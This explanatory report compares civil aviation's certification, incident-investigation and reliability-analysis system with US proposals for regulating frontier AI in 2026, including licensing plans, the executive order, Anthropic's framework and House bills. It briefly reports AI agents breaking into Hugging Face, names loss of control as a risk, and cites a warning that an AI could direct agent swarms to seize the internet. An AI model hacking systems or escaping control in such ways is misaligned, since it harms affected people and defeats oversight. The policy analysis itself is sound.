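# What Aviation Safety Can and Cannot Teach the Governance of Frontier AI

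## What keeps airliners safe, and why is AI compared with them?

Aviation safety regulation is the system of approvals, inspections and investigations by which governments oversee civil aircraft. Governments began building it in the 1920s, and it now covers aircraft designs, factories, every individual aircraft, airlines and pilots. In recent years, some policymakers, researchers and AI company heads have proposed a similar system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others think the comparison is misleading or decades too early. People on both sides often have only one part of the aviation system in mind, so this section first describes the whole system.

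The safety record of airliners accounts for most of the appeal of comparing AI with them. According to ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, scheduled airlines had 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in 2025, or roughly one for every nine million flights, down from 0.27 per million in 2024. The rate can change this much in a year because fatal accidents are so rare. There were four in 2025 and ten in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, using its own definitions of which flights and events qualify. IATA's five-year averages, which are steadier, went from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

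### The approvals behind one airliner

An American company that wants to sell a new twin-engine jet to airlines first needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. The US regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules for civil aviation, issues the certificates and runs air traffic control.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a process that starts with a briefing and an application, in which the manufacturer states the aircraft's intended use. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. For a conventional airliner, most of those rules already exist. If the design has a novel feature that they don't cover, the FAA can add special conditions or accept that a different arrangement gives equivalent safety. Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for showing compliance with each regulation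 by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether the method is technically sound. Prototype inspections and flight tests follow. The manufacturer and the FAA agree in writing on what counts as passing before any flight tests that count toward certification.

The certificate covers the aircraft design and all its component parts, though the engines need their own type certificates. According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a manufacturer that later wants to make a major change to the approved design needs further approval, in the form of a supplemental or amended certificate.

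A factory can build a sound design badly, so the manufacturer needs a second approval, the production certificate. The FAA audits the company's quality system, which is its procedures for controlling materials, suppliers and inspections, and then allows it to build duplicates of the approved design. Each finished aircraft needs a third document, an airworthiness certificate. Under US regulations (eCFR), an airworthiness approval means that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A company with a production certificate can get the airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. The system stays affordable because the FAA examines one design in great depth and afterwards mostly has to make sure that the copies match it.

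To sell the jet in Europe, the company also needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA certifies designs and drafts safety rules for the EU, while national authorities do much of the everyday supervision of airlines. The US and EU systems are similar, and both call their certification procedures "Part 21". EU rules place more formal emphasis on the organisation that designs the aircraft, and *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* lists approval of that organisation as a prerequisite for product certification.

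An airline that buys the jet needs an operating certificate before it can sell tickets. The regulator looks at the airline's managers, manuals, maintenance programme and training, and usually wants to watch it run flights without paying passengers. Pilots also need licences. In the United States, an airline captain normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, a medical certificate and a type rating, which qualifies them to fly the particular model. Pilots return to the simulator for checks throughout their careers.

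### What happens after something goes wrong

All of these approvals come before the first passenger boards. The rest of the system relies on information from flights, and much of what an airline knows about its own risks comes from flights on which nobody got hurt. Onboard recorders log thousands of data points per flight, and analysts search them for trends such as approaches that are too fast or badly lined up with the runway. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can also file safety reports without fear of punishment.

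When an accident happens, a body that did not approve the aircraft investigates the cause. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that determines the probable cause of civil aviation accidents and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator matters because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes.

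Investigations can be slow and expensive. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching the ocean floor for the fuselage, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. They found that ice had made the speed sensors malfunction, that the autopilot had disengaged and that the pilots had then responded wrongly.

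A finding of this kind protects other passengers only once a regulator acts on it. The regulator usually issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates a given aircraft type to inspect, repair or modify it or, at worst, stop flying it. EASA issued one about the suspect speed sensors within three months of the Air France crash, well before searchers recovered the flight recorders. It could do so because every affected aircraft was on a register and the aircraft were similar enough for one order to apply to them all.

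The national bodies work within standards that 193 states agree through ICAO, a United Nations agency. One of these standards obliges a state to investigate accidents on its territory. ICAO can audit states, but it does not certify aircraft and has no inspectors who could shut down an airline. The states' average score for safety oversight reached 69 per cent in 2025. Aviation's accident rate is remarkably low despite large gaps in both oversight and accident investigation. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations, with a range from 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19 per cent in Africa.

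### What a frontier model is

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as text or computer code. To train the model, the developer (the company that makes it and decides on its release) runs it on an enormous amount of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Further training rewards the model for answers or actions the developer wants. Engineers choose the data, method and rewards, but they don't program the model's abilities line by line, as they would with ordinary software.

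Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation. Many laws and proposals use it to decide which models to cover because it is easier to measure than danger. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the threshold in EU law, which is 10^25 FLOP, or a one followed by 25 zeros. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and using it is rather like classifying aircraft by how much they cost to build.

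Developers test AI models with evaluations because nobody can confidently determine a model's abilities from its parameters. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help with the steps towards a biological weapon. Others examine how it tends to behave, including whether it follows instructions when it has an opportunity not to. When a model is released, its developer usually publishes the results, along with known risks and safeguards, in a document called a system card. A system card somewhat resembles the file behind a type certificate, but the developer writes it, and in most cases no regulator has agreed beforehand which results would be good enough. Kierans and colleagues complain that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims.

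Models reach users in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model quickly or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

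### One history, two lessons

Writers on AI safety borrowed from aviation well before the current argument about licensing. Will Hunt's 2020 report for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, examined how the aviation industry was adopting AI and found caution rather than the race to the bottom that others had feared. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommended two practices that don't require a regulator to approve anything: confidential reporting, and crew resource management, which trains junior pilots to speak up when the captain is making a mistake.

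The fullest recent case for copying the airlines is *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025). Higgins, who studies air travel safety at the University of North Dakota, emphasizes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group that industry, labour and government bodies formed in 1997. Its members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. Analysts could then look for the precursors of accidents across the whole industry instead of waiting for a crash. Higgins would like AI companies, regulators and academics to form a similar group, and he imagines a button on every AI interface that reports an unsafe answer to the company and the shared body.

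Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, but we can't tell from that figure how much data sharing contributed. The airlines in the group were already flying certified aircraft with licensed crews under a regulator that could take away their certificates. Some of the data came from recorders that the law required them to carry. A voluntary group of AI companies would start without any of these requirements. Higgins himself says the approach may not be the ultimate solution.

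Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in June 2026 for compulsory regulation modelled on the FAA. By August the investor David Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

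Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already used the history of flight to argue against regulation. Speaking to the BBC in 2023, he likened the worry about human-level AI to asking somebody in 1930 "how are you going to make a turbo-jet safe", when, as TechSpot quotes him, "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930". The better-known version, from a Financial Times interview that October reposted by Today in the Markets, makes the comparison with regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, though that wording is the newspaper's paraphrase. In the same interview, he called debate about existential risk "very premature" without a design that could rival a cat at learning. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* also quotes him calling the regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive".

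LeCun has a point that it is hard to write rules for machines that don't exist yet. Engineers in 1925 could not have written a useful standard for a pressurised jet cabin. Even when the first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, the accepted tests failed to reveal the metal fatigue that would break up two Comets in the air in 1954.

But 1925 is an awkward date for his argument, because the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act the next year and the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. It regulated the propeller aircraft then in use, which were killing people in crashes. By the time jets arrived, there were already inspectors, rules and a habit of investigating crashes. Higgins also thinks that today's AI industry resembles early aviation, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

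The 1925 argument works against detailed rules for some future superhuman system, but it is much weaker against rules for models already in use, unless those models are harmless. LeCun thought in 2023 that the alarming systems were still a long way off. Amodei said in 2026, about far more capable models, that "the risks are clearly here". Their disagreement is mainly about AI, so the history of aviation can't settle it.

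### Four conditions

Aviation can help answer the narrower question of which institutions would work if governments decided to regulate AI. Aviation's own institutions depend on four conditions, and some institutions depend more on one condition than on another.

- A mature physical technology. Engineers understand lift, loads and metal fatigue well enough to calculate what a part will bear and then check the answer. An airliner's wing has to carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a test rig can show whether it does.
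- Stable designs. A type certificate is worth its cost because the design stays largely the same for years while thousands of flights build up experience of it. Manufacturers do change designs, and the 737 MAX flew under an amended version of a certificate from the 1960s, but each major change needs approval.
- Clear definitions of failure. IATA's definition of an accident includes a threshold for damage, $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured reserve value, whichever is lower. ICAO draws the line elsewhere and gets a different total, yet an outsider can see why the totals differ. Investigators know when to start work, and regulators can tell whether the rate is falling.
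- A single dominant purpose. An airliner carries people and cargo from one airport to another. The manufacturer can state that use on the application, the FAA can choose rules and tests to suit it, and an airline that wanted to use the aircraft for something quite different would need fresh permission.

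## What would an FAA for frontier AI do?

People who ask for an FAA for AI mostly want a public body that can keep unsafe models away from users. They rarely want to copy the whole system of certificates, inspectors and investigators. Their proposals differ on who that body would be and which models it would examine, but they differ most on what happens if it does nothing. Under pre-market approval, which is the rule for airliners, a product stays off the market until a regulator approves it. Under a power to block, a developer may release its model unless an authority or a court stops it.

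### The first calls for a licence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known call for an AI regulator on 16 May 2023. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, testified beside him and also wanted an agency. He took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, as his model and asked for a safety review before any wide release.

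That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for an AI law that included licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, quotes the conditions. A developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting adverse incidents, and the regulator could audit any company that applied. The licence would resemble an airline's operating certificate more than an aircraft's type certificate, because these conditions mostly concern how a company runs itself rather than whether a particular model passes a test.

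Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether approval suits frontier AI at all. By approval regulation they mean a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments, with a minimum standard for those experiments. They find four areas of weak fit:

- The product is hard to define. A medicine is a known substance at a stated dose, while a model changes with further training, with its instructions and with the tools that people connect to it.
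- The harms involve Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for cases in which nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial can estimate how often a medicine damages the liver because the researchers know to check the liver.
- The risks may be transmissible. A bad medicine mostly hurts the patient who takes it, whereas a misused model can hurt people who have never heard of it.
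- Several parties share the work. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so a licence for the first company can miss what the others do.

Aviation has long dealt with the last two problems. Aircraft can crash into people on the ground, and manufacturers, airlines and repair shops each need their own certificate. Aviation has much less experience with an undefined product or with harms that nobody can estimate. Carpenter and Ezell criticize approval "simplistically applied", and think better testing and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

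### A type certificate for a model

*Certified Safe* follows the FAA's procedure much more closely than any of the later bills. It relies on a similarity between AI developers and aircraft manufacturers, which both design a product, spend heavily for months to get a version they can test, test it, release it and then monitor how it performs. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator would have few applications to review.

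The plan describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, placed in the Department of Energy to make the example concrete. A project goes through five phases and needs the agency's approval at the end of each one.

In the first phase, while the developer is still collecting ideas, it consults the agency informally and then reports how much training compute it intends to use. Only projects above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold no model had reached when the plan came out, automatically have to continue to the next phase. The agency can also require this of a somewhat smaller project if it has an unusual architecture or is expected to have new capabilities.

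The second phase ends with permission to train. To get it, the developer applies to a board of independent experts and senior officials, modelled on the boards that the FAA sets up for large aircraft projects. The application sets out the model's design and training data, the number of operations for each stage of training and the planned safety measures, and gives evidence that the data centres can keep out a stated class of thief. It must also forecast the model's abilities by giving expected scores, each with a tolerance range, at set checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Developers can estimate the scores of later checkpoints using scaling laws, which relate compute to performance. A developer risks a pause if its forecast is too low, but forecasting too high means paying for safeguards it doesn't need.

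In the third phase, training, the developer tests each checkpoint against the forecast and revises its later estimates if the result falls outside the range. The board can halt the run in extreme cases, for example if a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through and still seems likely to improve a lot.

While the computers are running, the agency and the developer write the documents that will decide whether the model can be released. The agency leads on the certification basis, which lists the requirements, and the developer leads on a plan with an experiment for each requirement. *Certified Safe* gives two examples of how exact the FAA's requirements are. A twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet above the take-off surface must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and each emergency lighting unit must have enough energy for ten minutes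 after an emergency landing. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. A requirement for AI might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test for bias. A model that could browse the internet by itself might get a special condition requiring it to respect the files that websites use to turn away automated visitors.

In the fourth phase, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the results satisfy the basis, the agency issues a deployment card listing the conditions under which people may legally use the model. The fifth phase covers safety and security after release and lasts as long as the model is in use.

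This is stricter than aviation in one respect. Boeing can start building a prototype without a type certificate, but the developer would need permission before training anything. The plan requires this because someone could steal a model as soon as it is trained, and the developer could use it internally without ever releasing it.

The plan in *Certified Safe* copies the FAA's procedure in detail but is weak on the certification basis, because it leaves the standards for others to write. For a conventional airliner, the FAA starts from an extensive set of existing rules. *Certified Safe* proposes no explicit list of requirements for AI and says a sufficient one would probably be longer than the whole plan. Its five main challenges include writing a complete list and inventing experiments that reliably demonstrate each item. It suggests that early versions may have to rely on broad principles.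 That is sensible, but a principle such as "gives no serious help to terrorists" leaves far more to the official in charge than a climb gradient of 1.2 per cent does.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

By contrast, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

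The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability to identify the models that the order covers, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Sacks, the investor who later mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release, CyberScoop reported in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also understood the order to apply only to models that are a large step up in hacking ability, which would exclude most new versions.

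Officials who find something alarming in such a review can't use the order to stop the release. But that same month, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a statute, because a law that specifies who may block a model, and on what evidence, also limits what an administration can do at short notice.

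### Anthropic's answer

Amodei responded to the order by asking for further regulation. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and early rules could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he believes proved that frontier models can threaten national security through hacking.

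Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if testing revealed an unacceptable risk. A public agency could do the testing itself, or it could authorise and inspect private evaluators, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

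Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), released alongside the essay, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts small companies, even if they train a powerful model. In aviation, by contrast, a small manufacturer's airliner needs the same certificate as Boeing's.

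Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model and, at least every six months, a report on their overall risks. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

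A government agency could step in after any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required documents;
- the evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards switched on.

The agency could fine a developer that violated the rules, bar it from deploying further covered models until it had corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

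Anthropic then offers several ways to limit the agency's power, which legislators can combine. One is to require the agency to sue, so that a court imposes the remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order, which would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option, "cabined discretion", forbids the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic's later draft bill uses the first option and leaves the decision to block a model to a federal judge.

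Limiting the agency's discretion would make the scheme very different from the FAA. If a developer and its evaluator both considered a model safe enough but the agency's own scientists disagreed, the scientists could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, was rushed or was denied access. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse a certificate because its own engineers aren't satisfied.

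The developer would not have to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model either. It publishes the system card when it deploys the model, while the evaluator reviews the most recent risk report, which could be nearly six months old. Amodei's essay compares frontier models to cars and drugs as well as to aeroplanes, and the framework looks most like American car regulation. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and sell them without prior approval, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards.

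### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act contains more legislative detail than the other proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a 269-page draft on many aspects of AI and then split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the safety of the most powerful models, on 23 July.

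The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Duties increase with the developer's size. Large developers must publish a risk management plan, have independent auditors check each year that they follow it, and issue a report before they deploy a new model, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Very large developers must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to continuously assess whether they are reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to PolicyRisk, another tracker, the two size thresholds are $50 million and $5 billion in revenue, and the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

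If one of these verifiers decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development or deployment. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the airworthiness directive, but a directive doesn't require an imminent catastrophe. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification and strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to push companies to close a gap before a catastrophe is imminent.

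Another House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors unveiled it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to pre-market approval. The bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered" models. Before first releasing such a model, and again after any substantial modification, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's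 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer told reporters that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. His list of dangers is shorter than Anthropic's. It leaves out loss of control and automated AI research, perhaps because the NSA can help more with weapons and hacking.

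By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law, and the voluntary order was the only one of these federal schemes in force. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said that the pieces of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go forward without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer formally introduced on 10 November, was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027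 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### If nobody decides

| Scheme | What triggers coverage | Who decides | What happens if nobody decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certificate | A new aircraft design | The FAA | The aircraft stays out of ordinary service | Anyone with a substantial interest in the order, in a federal appeals court |
| *Certified Safe* | A plan to train with more than 10^26 FLOP | A new federal agency and its board | No training, or no release | The developer, under the general rule for agency decisions |
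| June 2 executive order | Classified hacking benchmarks, if the developer volunteers | The developer | Release goes ahead | Nobody, as there is no binding decision |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in R&D | An agency or a court; a federal judge in the draft bill | Release goes ahead | The developer, through fast judicial review |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger developers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The model stays available | The developer, under the general rule for agency decisions |
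| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department rules | The NSA, through its recommendations | Release goes ahead after 30 or 60 days | The developer, under the general rule for agency decisions |

The general rule is that a company can challenge a final agency order in federal court, unless Congress provides otherwise.

Training compute is the most common trigger, but it becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters but did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps moving to a test of capabilities. The executive order already uses a capability test, though outsiders can't see it.

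The "FAA for AI" proposals mostly would not do what the FAA does. But *Certified Safe* would forbid release until the regulator approved, and licensing as Altman and the two senators described it would also require permission first. The default changed in 2026. Anthropic's framework, the FRONTIER Act and the "kill switch" bill all allow a model to be released unless somebody intervenes. The American AI Security Act makes the developer wait, but only until a deadline.

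*Certified Safe* argues that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a regulator that can order a recall can pull any model it dislikes, which makes it an approval regulator "in all but name". This would be true of a well-staffed agency that could act on its own judgement. An agency with tightly limited discretion cannot do that, and an emergency power does not cover a model that is merely untested. A recall also does not work for an open-weight model, since nobody can retrieve the copies.

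The default also determines who suffers when the regulator is understaffed. If the FAA has too few engineers, the manufacturer waits and complains to Congress, but if an AI agency that can only block releases has too few, the model is released and the public bears the risk, probably without noticing. Courts would worsen this imbalance. A developer could challenge an order to stop, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

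The 1938 drug law was a compromise much like Gottheimer's. A company had to submit evidence of safety and could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Congress passed the law after a medicine containing a toxic antifreeze killed over 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold. A deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also lets products go on sale because an overworked agency did not review them in time.

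There is still a decent case for starting with a power to block. The FAA's strict default is tolerable because a competent manufacturer knows what it has to prove and can expect a certificate once it does. No comparable rulebook exists for frontier models. An agency that had to approve each one today would be tempted to approve them all or hold them all back, and a court would struggle to say which decisions were unreasonable. Evaluation is a young science, and finding a specific danger that justifies blocking a model is easier than establishing that the model is safe. But a power to block gives the public less assurance than people probably expect from an FAA.

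### Aircraft now, nuclear material later

Amodei himself doesn't expect the aviation comparison to last. He writes that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon. Such systems would threaten humanity as a whole, and governments might need harsher measures than those he proposed in June. He doesn't want those measures yet, because he thinks rules should address the dangers now emerging while preparing for a faster response to the next ones.

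The change would affect when the rules apply as well as how strict they are. Governments control who may hold plutonium, guard it and keep count of it, rather than testing a batch and then releasing it to customers. A comparable regime for AI would have to begin while a model was still in training or running on the developer's own computers, when there is no release to approve or block. *Certified Safe* covers that stage with training permits and security levels for data centres, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend development. Anthropic's framework requires strong security and reports on risky models that developers use internally, but the blocking remedies it lists concern deployment.

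By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. New Jersey 101.5 reported his warning that in six months to a year, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. If he is right, systems he would compare to nuclear material could arrive before Congress has voted on rules for the systems he compares to aircraft.

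## Can a frontier model be shown safe by the methods used for aircraft?

A regulator that can approve or block models still needs a way to decide which ones are safe enough, and *Certified Safe* left most of that work to others. The usual method for aircraft systems is to list the ways each system could fail, set a limit on how often each failure may happen, and calculate whether the design stays within the limit. This works well for pumps and wiring but much less well for software, as aviation engineers have known for decades.

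### One in a billion

The US rule, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for airliners, covers systems and equipment such as hydraulics, electrics and flight controls. Other rules cover the strength of the wings and fuselage. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked wrongly. Each defined way a system can fail is called a failure condition, and its severity determines how often it may occur. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's official guidance on the rule, gives approximate limits as averages per flight hour.

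| Failure condition | Typical effect | Rough limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

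The rule itself requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and doesn't mention a billion. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The rule also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, so engineers have to assume that any one part will break and design the aircraft to survive it.

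Much depends on rating the severity of a failure correctly. The FAA doesn't think anyone can put useful probabilities on pilots' mistakes, so engineers have to judge whether a crew would cope. Boeing judged that pilots would quickly counter a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and rated the failure as less than catastrophic. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

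The figure of one in a billion, or 10^-9, comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10^-7 per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

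10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was assumed without a count. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft that meet them have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also warns that the values are not targets for the accident rate. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below 10^-9 does not make the design acceptable.

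A numerical reliability target at least gives engineers something to design to. In the 1970s, NASA was researching fly-by-wire, in which computers replace the mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. The FAA first proposed that the system be as reliable as the wings. Since wings don't fall off, this meant that the computers should never fail, which no engineer can show.

### When the multiplication breaks down

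Nobody can build a single computer that fails only once in a billion hours, so engineers reach that rate (10^-9 per hour) by combining parts that are each much less reliable.

Suppose an aircraft has three flight control computers, any one of which can fly it, and each fails about once in 10,000 hours. The aircraft would lose control on a one-hour flight only if all three failed. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-12, which is a thousand times lower than the limit. Engineers draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophe at the top and works down to its causes. The three failures go under an "and" gate because all of them have to happen.

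Now suppose that one computer failure in every thousand comes from something that disables all three at once, such as a shared power supply, leaking fluid or the same mistake in each computer's program. The tree needs an "or" gate and a second branch, with a probability of 10^-4 × 10^-3, or 10^-7. This brings the total to about 10^-7, a hundred times the limit. A fourth computer would hardly change the total, since the common cause would disable that one too.

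For this reason, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It is also wary of faults that stay hidden for many flights. In one of its examples, a failure with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 is catastrophic only if a hidden fault, with a probability of 4 in 1,000, is already present. Their combined probability is exactly 10^-9, but the design still doesn't comply, because the FAA limits the probability of the hidden fault to 1 in 1,000.

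### Aviation does not measure its own software

Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements or code, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistake and can fail under the conditions that trigger it. Testing every possible state would find the mistake, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, or may take too many tests. It therefore lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes that is more rigorous where a failure would do more damage.

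The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. The developer has to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and explain any code that no requirement calls for. For many of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.

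Level A also requires unusually thorough tests of the program's decisions. If the software deploys the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the throttle is closed, the testers need one pair of cases in which changing only the wheel condition changes the outcome, and another in which changing only the throttle condition does. Kierans and colleagues recommend this kind of documentation to AI developers because the FAA or EASA can use it to audit the work. They don't think it has stifled innovation in aviation.

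But none of this work produces a probability of failure. DO-178C warns engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate, so they can't give a flight control program a failure rate in the fault tree as they would a pump.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't supply the missing number. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and the British-based reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

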